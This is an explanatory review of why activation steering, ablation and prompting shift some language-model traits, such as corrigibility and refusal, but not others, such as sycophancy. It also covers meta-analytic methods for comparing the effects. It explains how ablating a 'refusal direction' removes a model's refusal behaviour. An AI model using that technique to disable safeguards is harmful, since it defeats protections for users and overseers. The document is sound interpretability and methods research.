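# Why behavioural interventions on language models work for some traits and fail for others

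## What the interventions do and how success is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers shape its general behaviour through training, which changes the network's weights. A behavioural intervention changes the model's behaviour while it runs, without changing the weights. The three common kinds are prompting, which puts an instruction in the input; steering, which adds a direction to the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer; and ablation, which removes such a direction. Each intervention targets a trait, which is a behaviour that someone wants more or less of, such as formality, emoji use or sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user whatever the facts).

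Results differ greatly between traits. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) steered seven traits in one chat model, using the same layer and multiplier for each, and recorded the probability the model gave to the answer that matched the trait. That probability rose from 0.57 to 0.83 for corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction from people, but fell from 0.63 to 0.60 for sycophancy, which the steering was meant to increase. Explaining such a difference requires knowing what the intervention changes inside the model and what the score measures.

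### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model used in many steering studies, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. Each layer takes the activation, computes an update from it, and adds the update back. Part of this computation is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The running sum is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) describes transformers in these terms. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

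Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a vector inserted at layer 13 remains in the input to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

### Prompting, steering and ablation

Prompting needs no access to the model's internals. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) puts a persona description before each question. Panickssery and colleagues wrote pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. A prompt also changes activations, but only through the tokens it adds, and its writer does not choose which activations change or by how much. Steering can add to a prompt's effect. In the corrigibility test, a favourable system prompt alone brought the probability to 0.79, and adding steering raised it to 0.93.

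Steering starts with finding a vector. An early method, Activation Addition, ran a single pair of contrasting prompts through the model and subtracted one activation from the other, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) recounts. One pair gives a noisy vector. Panickssery and colleagues therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs and called the method contrastive activation addition. Their material was multiple-choice questions. One asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" as the options. The researchers appended the letter that matched the trait, recorded the activation at that letter, did the same with the opposite letter, and subtracted. The two inputs differ only in the final letter, so most of what the question itself contributes cancels out. The average of these differences is the steering vector:

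v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

This is the difference of means. At run time the experimenter replaces each activation h at the chosen layer with

h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the trait.

Studies that use these formulas still differ in ways that affect their results. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt, while Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, add it only at the last token. Values of the strength α also aren't directly comparable across layers or models, because the size of activations varies between them. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore also reports the added vector's length as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer.

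Ablation uses a unit direction r, usually the steering vector scaled to length 1. The dot product r·h, called the projection, measures how far the activation extends along r. Ablation subtracts exactly that part:

h − r(r·h)

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ablate the refusal direction at every layer and every token, so the model can never write it back into the residual stream. When they add a vector instead, they do so at only one layer. Ablation is therefore a much more thorough intervention than steering by subtracting the vector.

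Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the average activation is (3, 2) with the trait and (1.8, 0.4) without it. The difference v is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, so r = (0.6, 0.8) and v = 2r. A new activation h = (2, 1) has projection 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Steering with α = 1 adds 2r and gives (3.2, 2.6), with projection 4.0. Ablation subtracts 2.0 × r and gives (0.8, −0.6), with projection 0. The table compares this activation with one whose projection is negative before either intervention.

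| Activation | Projection | After adding 2r | Projection | After ablation | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.0 | (3.2, 2.6) | 4.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| (0.2, −1.4) | −1.0 | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

Steering shifts both activations by the same amount and keeps the distance between them. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises steering for ignoring how much of the behaviour is already present, so that one strength leaves different inputs at different levels, here 4.0 and 1.0. Ablation brings both activations to the same point, so the difference between them is no longer available to later layers. It also raises the projection of the lower one from −1.0 to 0, so removing a direction does not necessarily reduce the trait on every input. Zero is not a neutral value either, because activations without the trait average 1.4 on this direction, well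 above where ablation puts them.

Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce a behaviour, and removing it (ablation) tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Jalal-Kamali (2026) did both for one pattern of response in a Llama model in *From Behavior to Mechanism*. Adding the direction raised the pattern's rate from 0% to 86%, so the direction was usually enough to produce it. Ablation cut the pattern's natural rate by more than half, so the pattern depended only partly on the direction. A random direction of the same length changed nothing.

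### The linear representation hypothesis

Steering and ablation with a single vector make sense only if the trait corresponds to a direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) informally describes the general idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in some space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) distinguishes a strong version, in which all or nearly all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Braun considers the strong version almost certainly false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several counterexamples to it, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

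The weak version has plenty of support, for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal among others, but it doesn't establish whether the next trait someone wants to steer is linear. Lee and colleagues go further and argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. Their best example is a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers instead labelled the same pieces as the current player's or the opponent's. An experimenter's label for a trait may also fail to match what the model represents, which would make steering less effective even if the model's own features were perfectly linear. Lee and colleagues add that the main mathematical results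 supporting the hypothesis cover only the last layer, whereas most steering happens in the middle layers.

*From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues that steering does not need the hypothesis to hold everywhere, because a local approximation can still be useful. This is a fair defence of steering as a tool, but it does not help predict which traits will respond, since the approximation may be better for some traits than for others. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) states that steering raises a concept's log-probability linearly when the concept lies along a direction, and that the effect is less clear otherwise. The hypothesis is best treated as an assumption that may hold for some traits and fail for others, and later evidence tests it.

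### Outcome measures

The simplest measure uses a question with two answers, one of which shows the trait. Tan and colleagues measure the model's propensity on that question by the logit difference, which is the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the other.

An invented example of a trait is frugality, a tendency to recommend the cheaper option. The model is asked whether a student should buy (A) a refurbished laptop or (B) a new one. Without steering, the logits are 1.0 for A and 2.0 for B, so the difference (A minus B) is −1.0 and A has a probability of 0.27. A steering strength of 1 raises the difference to +1.5 and the probability to 0.82, which is a clear success by this measure.

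To summarise the effect across strengths, Tan and colleagues measure the average logit difference at seven values of α between −1.5 and 1.5 and fit a straight line. They call the slope steerability. If the frugality results lie on a line, its slope is 2.5 logits per unit of strength. A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

Many papers, including that of Panickssery and colleagues, report probabilities instead. On the probability scale, a trait that the model already shows strongly can look unsteerable even if its logits move as much as any other trait's. A gain of 2.5 logits moved the probability of the laptop answer from 0.27 to 0.82. If the model had started with a logit difference of +3.0, the same gain would have moved the probability from 0.95 to just under 1. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) makes a related allowance when it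 scores written answers. It classes a trait as "natural", not as a failure of steering, if the unsteered model already scores at least 70 out of 100 and steering adds at most 10 points.

Those written answers need a different measure, usually scores from another language model acting as a judge. Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 score each answer from 0 to 100 separately for how strongly it showed the trait under a trait-specific rubric, how logical and fluent it was (coherence), and whether it kept to the question (relevance). Panickssery and colleagues used a scale of 1 to 10, and Raj used 0 to 4. *Curveball Steering* (2026) uses answer probabilities for some traits and a judge for others, so even two effects in the same paper may be in different units.

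Suppose the model steered towards frugality is asked to plan a weekend in Lisbon, and it writes "save on the cheap, save cheap, save" for half a page without reaching an itinerary. The judge might give it 35 for the trait, hardly above the unsteered model's 30, with 15 for coherence and 5 for relevance. The vector is the same as in the laptop question, but that answer was measured on a single token, so a modest push towards one letter was enough. A written answer runs to hundreds of tokens. The push acts on all of them, and every odd word becomes part of the input for the next.

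In Raj's experiments, steering that worked on two-option questions did not always work on free answers. Raj chose vectors and strengths for four models on two-option questions, then had a judge score free answers to 24 prompts for each of three traits. The average sycophancy score moved as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with steering against the trait and 2.77 with steering towards it. Refusal fell from 2.62 to 2.25 under negative steering, but positive steering also lowered it, to 2.51. Steering in either direction raised the score for hallucination, the tendency to state made-up facts, from 1.86 to about 2.08. Nobody checked the judge against human ratings and there were few prompts, so small differences deserve little weight. The failure of hallucination scores to follow the direction of steering is harder to dismiss, because the same vectors had moved the two-option answers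 as intended.

### What "it works" can mean

A report that steering works for some trait may mean that the trait shifted on average, that it shifted on most individual inputs, or that the model's text was still usable afterwards. Any one of these can be true without the others.

A mean gain alone doesn't show that most inputs moved in the intended direction, because large gains on a minority can outweigh small losses on the rest. If four questions out of ten gain 4 logits and six lose 1, the mean gain is still 1.0. Tan and colleagues therefore scored every input separately, and for several traits they found that almost half of the inputs moved opposite to the intended direction.

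An intervention must also leave the text usable, which is often harder than changing the trait. Bas and Novak found that steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted ones, and 44.0 for relevance, against 78.6 and 82.4 for their two prompting baselines. Coherence fell steadily as strength increased, so part of that loss may come from strengths that nobody would choose in practice. Raj guarded against such strengths by accepting only those that kept losses on three standard knowledge and reasoning tests within a set limit, then checking the chosen settings on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, 24 settings qualified. On the new questions, 23 of them still changed the trait, but only 9 stayed within the limit. Raj notes that a limit this strict is sensitive to sampling noise. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 settings passed both checks, but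 accuracy on school mathematics problems, which the limit did not cover, still fell by about 10 points on average.

Comparing traits at one fixed intervention strength can be misleading. A trait may score badly only because it needed a stronger intervention, or because the intervention was already strong enough to make the text incoherent. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) avoids this problem by finding, for each trait, the strength at which coherence equals 80 and reporting the trait score there.

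## How meta-analysis measures and explains variation

Two traits can appear to respond differently to the same intervention because their true responses differ, or only because the experimenter tested too few questions to measure either one accurately. Meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from separate studies, offers ways to distinguish these cases and to test whether some property of the traits explains the real differences. Much of the guidance comes from medicine, including *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* by Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), part of the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing clinical trials. Each result in a medical review usually comes from a separate trial, whereas a single paper on steering may report many results, each typically the effect on one trait in one model.

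### Effect sizes and weights

An effect size puts results from different scales on a common one. For scores, the usual choice is the standardised mean difference:

d = (mean score with the intervention − mean score without it) / standard deviation of the scores

If a judge's average score rises from 30 to 45 on a 100-point scale, and the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 20, then d = 0.75. A rise from 3.0 to 4.5 on a 10-point scale with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same value. Hedges' g, which many meta-analyses report, is d with a slight correction for small samples.

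Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) note in *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis of people working with generative AI, that putting outcomes on a common scale does not make gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality interchangeable. The standard deviation also depends on the questions. If a more uniform set of questions halved it to 10, the same 15-point rise would give d = 1.5.

The log odds ratio is a common effect size for answers with two options. On a single two-option question, the logit difference that Tan and colleagues use is the logarithm of the odds, so a change in it is a log odds ratio. Deeks and colleagues note that if the odds ratio is the same everywhere but baseline rates vary, differences in probability must vary too. An analyst who pooled changes in probability could therefore find that traits responded very differently, even if the intervention changed their logits by the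 same amount.

Every effect also has a standard error (SE), which measures how much the estimate would vary if the experimenter repeated the test with fresh questions. The inverse-variance method gives each effect y a weight w = 1/SE², so precise results count for more:

mean = Σwy / Σw, with standard error 1/√Σw

In an invented example, six traits, A to F, have effects of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Each effect has a standard error of 0.1, which is roughly what 200 answers with the intervention and 200 without it would give. All six weights are 100, so the mean is 0.55. Its standard error is 1/√600, or 0.041, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.47 to 0.63, a range that contains none of the six effects.

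The interval is so narrow because the usual calculation uses a common-effect model, in which every trait has the same true effect and the results differ only by chance.

### Cochran's Q, I² and τ²

Cochran's Q tests that assumption by adding up the weighted squared distances from the mean:

Q = Σw(y − mean)²

Trait A lies 0.45 below the mean and contributes 100 × 0.45² = 20.25. The six contributions add up to Q = 77.5. If all traits had the same true effect, Q would on average equal its degrees of freedom, the number of effects minus one, which is 5 here. It would exceed 11.1 only one time in twenty, so a value of 77.5 rules out a common effect.

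With few or imprecise results, Q often misses real heterogeneity, and with many it can detect differences too small to matter. Higgins and Thompson therefore proposed I² in *Quantifying heterogeneity in a meta-analysis* (2002), as the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from true differences and not from sampling error:

I² = (Q − degrees of freedom) / Q

In the example this is 72.5/77.5, or 93.5%. When the formula gives a negative number, analysts set I² to zero.

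I² depends on how precise the results are, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that effects differ by a lot, though people often read it that way (Higgins and López-López, 2025, *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*). If true effects had a standard deviation of only 0.02, too small to matter in practice, but huge test sets brought each standard error down to 0.005, I² would be 94%, about the same as in the six-trait example. This matters for language models because a researcher can easily generate thousands of answers. When Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs (2025) pooled 195 accuracy figures for programs that classify the sentiment of tweets, Q was 518,042.

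The size of the differences themselves is given by τ², the variance of the true effects. The random-effects model splits each result into three parts:

y = μ + u + e

Here μ is the average true effect, u is the trait's own departure from it, with variance τ², and e is sampling error. The simplest estimate of τ², by DerSimonian and Laird, is

τ² = (Q − degrees of freedom) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw)

which in the example gives 72.5/500 = 0.145. Because all the standard errors are equal, there is an easy check. The six estimates have a variance of 0.155, sampling error accounts for 0.1² = 0.01 of it, and 0.145 remains. The square root, τ = 0.38, is in the same units as the effects and is the more useful number to report. Deeks and colleagues note that newer estimators perform better, although the choice seldom changes the average much.

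A random-effects analysis uses the weights 1/(SE² + τ²), which are much more equal than common-effect weights. If the experimenter had tested trait A on four times as many questions, its standard error would have halved. Under the common-effect model, its weight would rise from 100 to 400 and pull the mean down from 0.55 to 0.40. Under the random-effects model, with τ² still at 0.145, its weight would rise only from 6.5 to 6.8, and the mean would hardly move, because measuring one trait very precisely provides little information about the others.

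### Prediction intervals

With the original data, the random-effects mean is still 0.55, but its standard error rises to 0.16 and its confidence interval widens to between 0.23 and 0.87. This interval is for the average effect across traits, but someone about to steer a seventh trait wants to know the likely effect on that trait. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) shows how misleading the average can be by comparing eight real trials with no detectable heterogeneity to 80 artificial ones whose results varied widely. Both sets gave exactly the same mean and confidence interval.

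They proposed reporting a prediction interval as well, for the true effect in a new but similar study:

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the mean, and t comes from the t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of effects. With six traits, t is 2.78 and the interval runs from about −0.60 to 1.70. The average effect is clearly positive, but the effect on another trait could be zero or negative.

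The exact limits are not very reliable. The formula in the Cochrane Handbook uses k − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives −0.51 to 1.61, and some software uses the normal distribution by default, which gives −0.26 to 1.36. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) finds no convincing theoretical basis for k − 2 degrees of freedom. Its simulations also show that 95% coverage holds at best as an average over many meta-analyses. With few studies, many intervals cover nearly all of the true effects while others cover far fewer. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) reports that for standard methods even the average can fall well below 95%.

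The formula also assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution, and in this example they don't. The most likely value under the model is 0.55, in the middle of a gap between 0.3 and 0.8, and the lower limit of −0.60 implies strong reversals that no trait came close to showing. When effects fall into two clusters like this, an analyst should look for a property that separates them.

### Subgroups and meta-regression

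Suppose traits D, E and F concern writing style, and A, B and C concern factual judgement. The average effect is 0.9 for the style traits and 0.2 for the judgement traits. The table shows how much each trait contributes to Q before and after the split.

| Trait | Type | Effect | Contribution to Q around the overall mean | Contribution to Q around its group's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Judgement | 0.1 | 20.25 | 1 |
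| B | Judgement | 0.2 | 12.25 | 0 |
| C | Judgement | 0.3 | 6.25 | 1 |
| D | Style | 0.8 | 6.25 | 1 |
| E | Style | 0.9 | 12.25 | 0 |
| F | Style | 1.0 | 20.25 | 1 |
| Total | | | 77.5 | 4 |

The residual Q is 4, with 4 degrees of freedom because the analyst has now estimated two means from six effects. Chance alone would produce a Q of 4 on average. The other 73.5 comes from the difference between the groups and has 1 degree of freedom. The moderator, trait type, therefore accounts for all of the excess variation.

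A valid subgroup test compares the groups' effects directly. Deeks and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of checking whether the effect is significant in one group and not in the other. If both groups have an estimated effect of 0.3, but the standard error is 0.1 in one and 0.2 in the other, only the first effect is significant even though the estimates are the same.

Meta-regression does the same job with an equation, and it can also handle moderators that are numbers, such as a trait's baseline propensity:

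y = β₀ + β₁x + u + e

If x is 1 for style traits and 0 for judgement traits, the example gives β₀ = 0.2 and β₁ = 0.7. The term u is now the heterogeneity that the moderator doesn't explain. Thompson and Higgins (2002), in *How should meta-regression analyses be undertaken and interpreted?*, advise using both sampling variance and this residual heterogeneity to weight each study. Leaving out u means assuming that the moderators explain all the heterogeneity, and makes their effects look more certain than they are.

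R² is the proportional fall in τ² when the moderator is added to the model. In the example, τ² falls from 0.145 to 0, so R² is 100%. The prediction interval for a new style trait, which had ranged from a reversed effect to a very large one, narrows to between 0.74 and 1.06. However, an estimate of zero residual heterogeneity from only six traits is weak evidence that there is none, so the new interval is almost certainly too narrow.

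### When two moderators overlap

We can't attribute the difference to trait type if the researchers also scored the two types of trait differently. Suppose they scored the three style traits by multiple choice and the three judgement traits by having a judge read free answers. Then x = 1 means both "style" and "multiple choice". The regression still gives a difference of 0.7 and an R² of 100%, but trait type could account for all, some or none of that difference. An equation with separate coefficients for trait type and scoring method would fit equally well with 0.7 and 0, 0 and 0.7, or any other pair that adds up to 0.7.

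Asking more questions per trait would not help, nor would testing more traits in the same pattern. The researchers would have to break the pattern, ideally by scoring the same traits using both two-option and free answers. The risk is realistic, since Raj found that vectors that moved two-option answers in the intended direction did not always move free answers that way.

Overlap is usually partial in practice, which makes it harder to notice. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, compared language models with people as persuaders, using 12 effects from 7 studies. The average difference was close to zero (g = 0.02), with an I² of 76%. When they tested moderators one at a time, none of the three (model, topic and format, meaning a single message or a conversation) made a significant difference. In a joint regression all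 three did, and R² was 82%. The coefficient for single messages went from −0.05 in the separate test to −0.49 in the joint regression, and the coefficient comparing GPT-3 models with GPT-4 models changed sign.

Their list of studies helps explain this instability. Every GPT-3 study used single messages, and every Claude study used conversations. Only GPT-4 appears with both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health. To separate format from topic, the regression has to estimate the difference between politics and health from the GPT-3 studies and assume that it also holds for GPT-4. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the joint model may overfit.

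Pooling more studies doesn't solve the problem if the moderators still overlap. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers. AI help improved people's performance more when the AI alone was better than the person alone, but this advantage was concentrated in decision tasks, so relative ability and task type partly overlap. They ran a separate meta-regression for each moderator and call the results exploratory, because separate regressions can't isolate each moderator's contribution. Their caution is right, and it also applies to any comparison of traits that different laboratories steered with different methods.

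### Few traits and many possible moderators

Deeks and colleagues advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies, and suggest at least ten for each moderator. The six-trait example falls short of that minimum, but an ordinary significance test would not reveal the problem, because the difference of 0.7 is 8.6 times its standard error, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence.

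In a 2004 paper, Higgins and Thompson showed that standard meta-regression produces far too many false positives when there are many moderators and the studies are few and heterogeneous. They recommended a permutation test, which reassigns the moderator's values among the studies and counts how often the association is at least as strong as the observed one. Six traits can be divided into two labelled groups of three in only 20 ways. The actual division and the same division with the labels swapped both give the largest possible difference, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This is the lowest p-value the test can give for six traits split three and three, however large the difference.

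The same arithmetic shows that analysts who choose moderators after seeing the results can easily mistake chance for an explanation. An irrelevant property that three of the six traits happen to share has a one in ten chance of perfectly separating the high effects from the low ones. An analyst who tried ten unrelated properties of this kind would have a 65% chance of finding at least one that did so. Thompson and Higgins regard such data dredging as the main pitfall of meta-regression. Analysts can guard against it by naming a few moderators in advance, each with a reason to expect an effect. This is difficult for steering, because anyone who proposes a moderator now has probably read that refusal responds well and sycophancy often doesn't. A fair test therefore needs traits whose results the analyst has not seen.

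A high R² doesn't rule out overfitting, because R² tends to rise as terms are added. Rohde and colleagues fitted a model with 29 terms to results from only 20 studies, and it explained 33% of the variance between studies. A model with six terms explained 34%.

### Several effects from one paper or model

The formulas so far treat effects as independent, which they rarely are in steering research. Traits from one paper share a model, a layer, a judge and a way of writing questions, and two interventions on the same trait may use the same unsteered answers as a baseline. A generous judge may inflate all the effects it scores.

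A multilevel model makes room for this by splitting the variation into more parts. Rohde and colleagues write each result i from study j as

yᵢⱼ = μ + ξⱼ + ζᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where ξⱼ is what all results from study j have in common, ζᵢⱼ is what is particular to one result, and eᵢⱼ is sampling error. They attributed about 71% of the heterogeneity to differences between studies and 29% to differences within them. For steering, the same split could show whether results differ mainly between traits in the same paper or mainly between papers.

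Treating effects from the same model as independent can make standard errors much too small. Suppose someone steers 20 traits in each of three models, and the true effects have a variance of 0.07 between models and another 0.07 between traits within a model. If all 60 effects were independent, the standard error of the mean would be 0.048, ignoring sampling error. Because effects from the same model are correlated, it is actually √(0.07/3 + 0.07/60), or 0.157, more than three times as large. Adding traits hardly reduces it, because there are still only three models. The small number of models also limits how precisely a meta-analysis can estimate the effect of any moderator that varies only between models, such as model size.

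Robust variance estimation groups related effects into clusters and computes standard errors from how far whole clusters depart from the fitted model. The analyst does not have to specify exactly how the effects within a cluster are related. Vaccaro and colleagues combined this method with a three-level model, treated each experiment as a cluster, and based the degrees of freedom on the number of experiments, not on the much larger number of effects. Their main comparison had 451 experiments. With three models, or even ten papers, there would be far fewer clusters from which to estimate the standard errors.

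### Patterns across studies and within them

A relationship between study averages may not hold within any of the studies. Assuming that it does is a mistake statisticians call ecological bias, or the ecological fallacy. In a hypothetical example, researchers test two traits in each of three models to see whether traits that a model already shows strongly are easier to increase.

| Model | Baseline propensity of its two traits (0–100) | Effects | Average baseline | Average effect |
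|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 and 30 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 40 and 60 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 70 and 90 | 0.9 and 0.7 | 80 | 0.8 |

Across the three models, a higher average baseline goes with a larger average effect, but within each model, traits with higher baselines show smaller effects. Someone who used the averages to choose which trait to steer in model 2 would choose wrongly. A meta-regression can separate the two patterns if it includes both each model's average baseline and each trait's distance from that average, but this requires results for individual traits, which papers do not always report.

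Geissbühler, Hincapié and colleagues (2021) examined medical meta-regressions and found that 65% were at risk of the ecological fallacy and 17% of overfitting (*Most published meta-regression analyses based on aggregate data suffer from methodological pitfalls*).

Using baseline propensity as a moderator raises a further problem, because the gain is calculated by subtracting the baseline. If a trait's true baseline is 50 but a sample of questions gives 55 by chance, a steered score of 70 looks like a gain of 15 instead of 20. A baseline that is too low by chance makes the gain look larger. Sampling error alone therefore produces a negative correlation between baseline and gain, which Deeks and colleagues describe as regression to the mean. Special methods can correct for this in published data, but an experimenter can avoid it more simply by using one set of questions to measure the baseline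 as a moderator and another to calculate the gain.

### Selective publication

All these methods assume that the available results are a fair sample. If researchers tend to leave out traits that fail to respond, the average will be too high and the variation may look too small. If nobody published effects below 0.25, for example, traits A and B would drop out of the example and the mean would rise from 0.55 to 0.75. The apparent difference between style and judgement traits would also shrink from 0.7 to 0.6, so selection can make a real moderator look weaker.

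The usual checks for publication bias look for a link between effect size and precision. Small, imprecise studies need large effects to reach significance, so if researchers publish mainly significant results, the published small studies will show larger effects than the large ones. A funnel plot displays effects against their standard errors, Egger's test tests whether the plot is lopsided, and trim-and-fill estimates how many studies are missing and adds them back. These checks can disagree. Hölbling and colleagues found a significant Egger's test while trim-and-fill added no studies, as did Vaccaro and colleagues for the comparison with people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues rightly say that the trim-and-fill result does not remove the concern raised by Egger's test. A lopsided plot can also have causes other than publication bias, such as small studies using stronger interventions.

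Egger's test has a more basic limitation for steering. Researchers often test every trait in a paper on the same number of questions, which gives the results similar standard errors. In the six-trait example the standard errors are identical, so the test could not detect that traits A and B were missing. Detecting that kind of selection requires a list of all the traits the researchers tried, including those they did not report.

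## What surveys of published steering papers show

*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 130 papers and records which traits each one tried to control and whether it succeeded. In the survey, representation engineering means any method that finds how a model represents a concept and then changes that representation. This includes methods that train new weights as well as steering and ablation, so the survey's counts cover more than changes made while the model runs.

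They started from three early papers, followed the later papers that cited them, searched for terms such as "activation steering", and checked the reference lists of relevant papers. They aimed for complete coverage only of papers published by 31 August 2024, though they added many later ones. A lot of work falls outside their search. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works, including 48 on methods that act on internal states. Of those 48, 29 date from 2026. Huang chose to emphasise steering, so these figures don't measure the growth of the whole field.

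### Successes and failures by type

| Type of concept | Example | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level behaviours | Honesty | 56 | 8 | 88% |
| Tasks | Classification | 11 | 4 | 73% |
| Language and style | Genre | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Knowledge and beliefs | The user's age | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Content | Weddings | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Values, goals and ethical principles | Utilitarian reasoning | 7 | 1 | 88% |
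| Linguistic or grammatical features | Verb conjugation | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Total | | 107 | 14 | 88% |

Wehner and colleagues' second table lists the concepts that researchers have steered most often. They define success in this table as a significant improvement over the uncontrolled model in the measure of the concept, and they presumably used the same definition for the first table.

| Concept | Experiments | Successes | Failures |
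|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Harmfulness | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Toxicity | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Fairness | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Refusal | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Sentiment | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Privacy | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 85 | 83 | 2 |

The survey warns against taking these rates at face value, because experiments that fail to control a concept are less likely to be published. The second table may also favour successes because it includes only concepts "controlled" in at least five papers. The survey's text cites five papers on sycophancy, three that controlled it and two that did not, yet sycophancy is missing from the table. If the threshold counted only successes, concepts with mixed results would be more likely to be left out.

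Tasks have the lowest success rate in the first table, at 73% against 91% for all other types together. If the type of concept made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this unusual would be 0.07 by Fisher's exact test. Comparing tasks with high-level behaviours alone gives 0.23. The 0.07 overstates the evidence, because tasks stand out only after comparing all seven types. A chi-squared test of the whole table gives about 0.36, although it is only approximate with so few failures.

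The lower rate for tasks could therefore easily be chance, but the types may still differ in how well they respond, because the 95% confidence intervals for the success rate are wide, at 45% to 92% for tasks and 69% to 100% for language and style.

### Why counting successes cannot rank traits

Statisticians call this kind of comparison vote counting, because each result counts as one vote for or against. The method ignores the size of each effect and the precision of each estimate. More papers would narrow the confidence intervals but would not fix this flaw.

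Suppose ten laboratories steer a trait whose true effect is d = 0.3, and each compares 50 steered answers with 50 unsteered ones. The standard error is 0.2, so on average about three of the ten will find a significant effect. Another ten laboratories steer a trait whose true effect is d = 0.1, but each generates 5,000 answers per condition. Their standard error is 0.02, so nearly all of them will find a significant effect. A count of significant results would probably favour the second trait, although its effect is only a third as large.

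A significant improvement over no intervention is also weak evidence of control. The average can rise while many inputs move the wrong way or the text becomes incoherent, and a random vector can sometimes have a sizeable effect. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy with a vector that raised the logit difference between two answers by 4.23. They also tried 320 random directions, scaled so that each disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did. The top 5% of these raised the logit difference by about 2.35 or more, over half the real vector's effect. The real vector had a larger effect than all 320, which is good evidence that its direction mattered. But a survey that compares results only with the unsteered model could count some of the random directions as successes too.

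Selective reporting makes the tallies even less reliable. If four failed attempts to steer style went unpublished, the true success rate for style would be 10 in 14, or 71%, slightly below the rate for tasks. This is a realistic concern because, of the 87 papers for which Wehner and colleagues give publication statistics, 60 mainly aimed to improve methods and only 3 to evaluate them. They observe that papers proposing a method rarely show where it fails, whereas neutral evaluations often find such cases. Egger's test cannot correct the tallies because it needs effect sizes and standard errors. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) warns that, even with those data, such tests can miss real bias or indicate bias that isn't there when effects vary across studies.

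In the survey's comparison with prompting, representation engineering controlled the concept better in 18 papers and worse in 7, but Wehner and colleagues caution that most of these comparisons come from papers on representation engineering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, under one protocol on two Gemma 2 models. No activation steering method produced stronger expression of the target concept than the main prompting baseline without also causing more side effects. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the survey's count ignores side effects and the newer experiment used mainly concrete topics, for which an earlier benchmark had already found prompting better. Still, the controlled comparison deserves more weight than the 18 to 7 count.

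### Conflicting results

According to the survey, Panickssery et al., Stickland et al. and Templeton et al. all controlled sycophancy, but Paulo et al. and van der Weij et al. could not reproduce this. In one of Panickssery et al.'s tests, steering towards sycophancy made the sycophantic answer slightly less likely, so whether their paper counts as a success depends on which of its experiments a reader considers.

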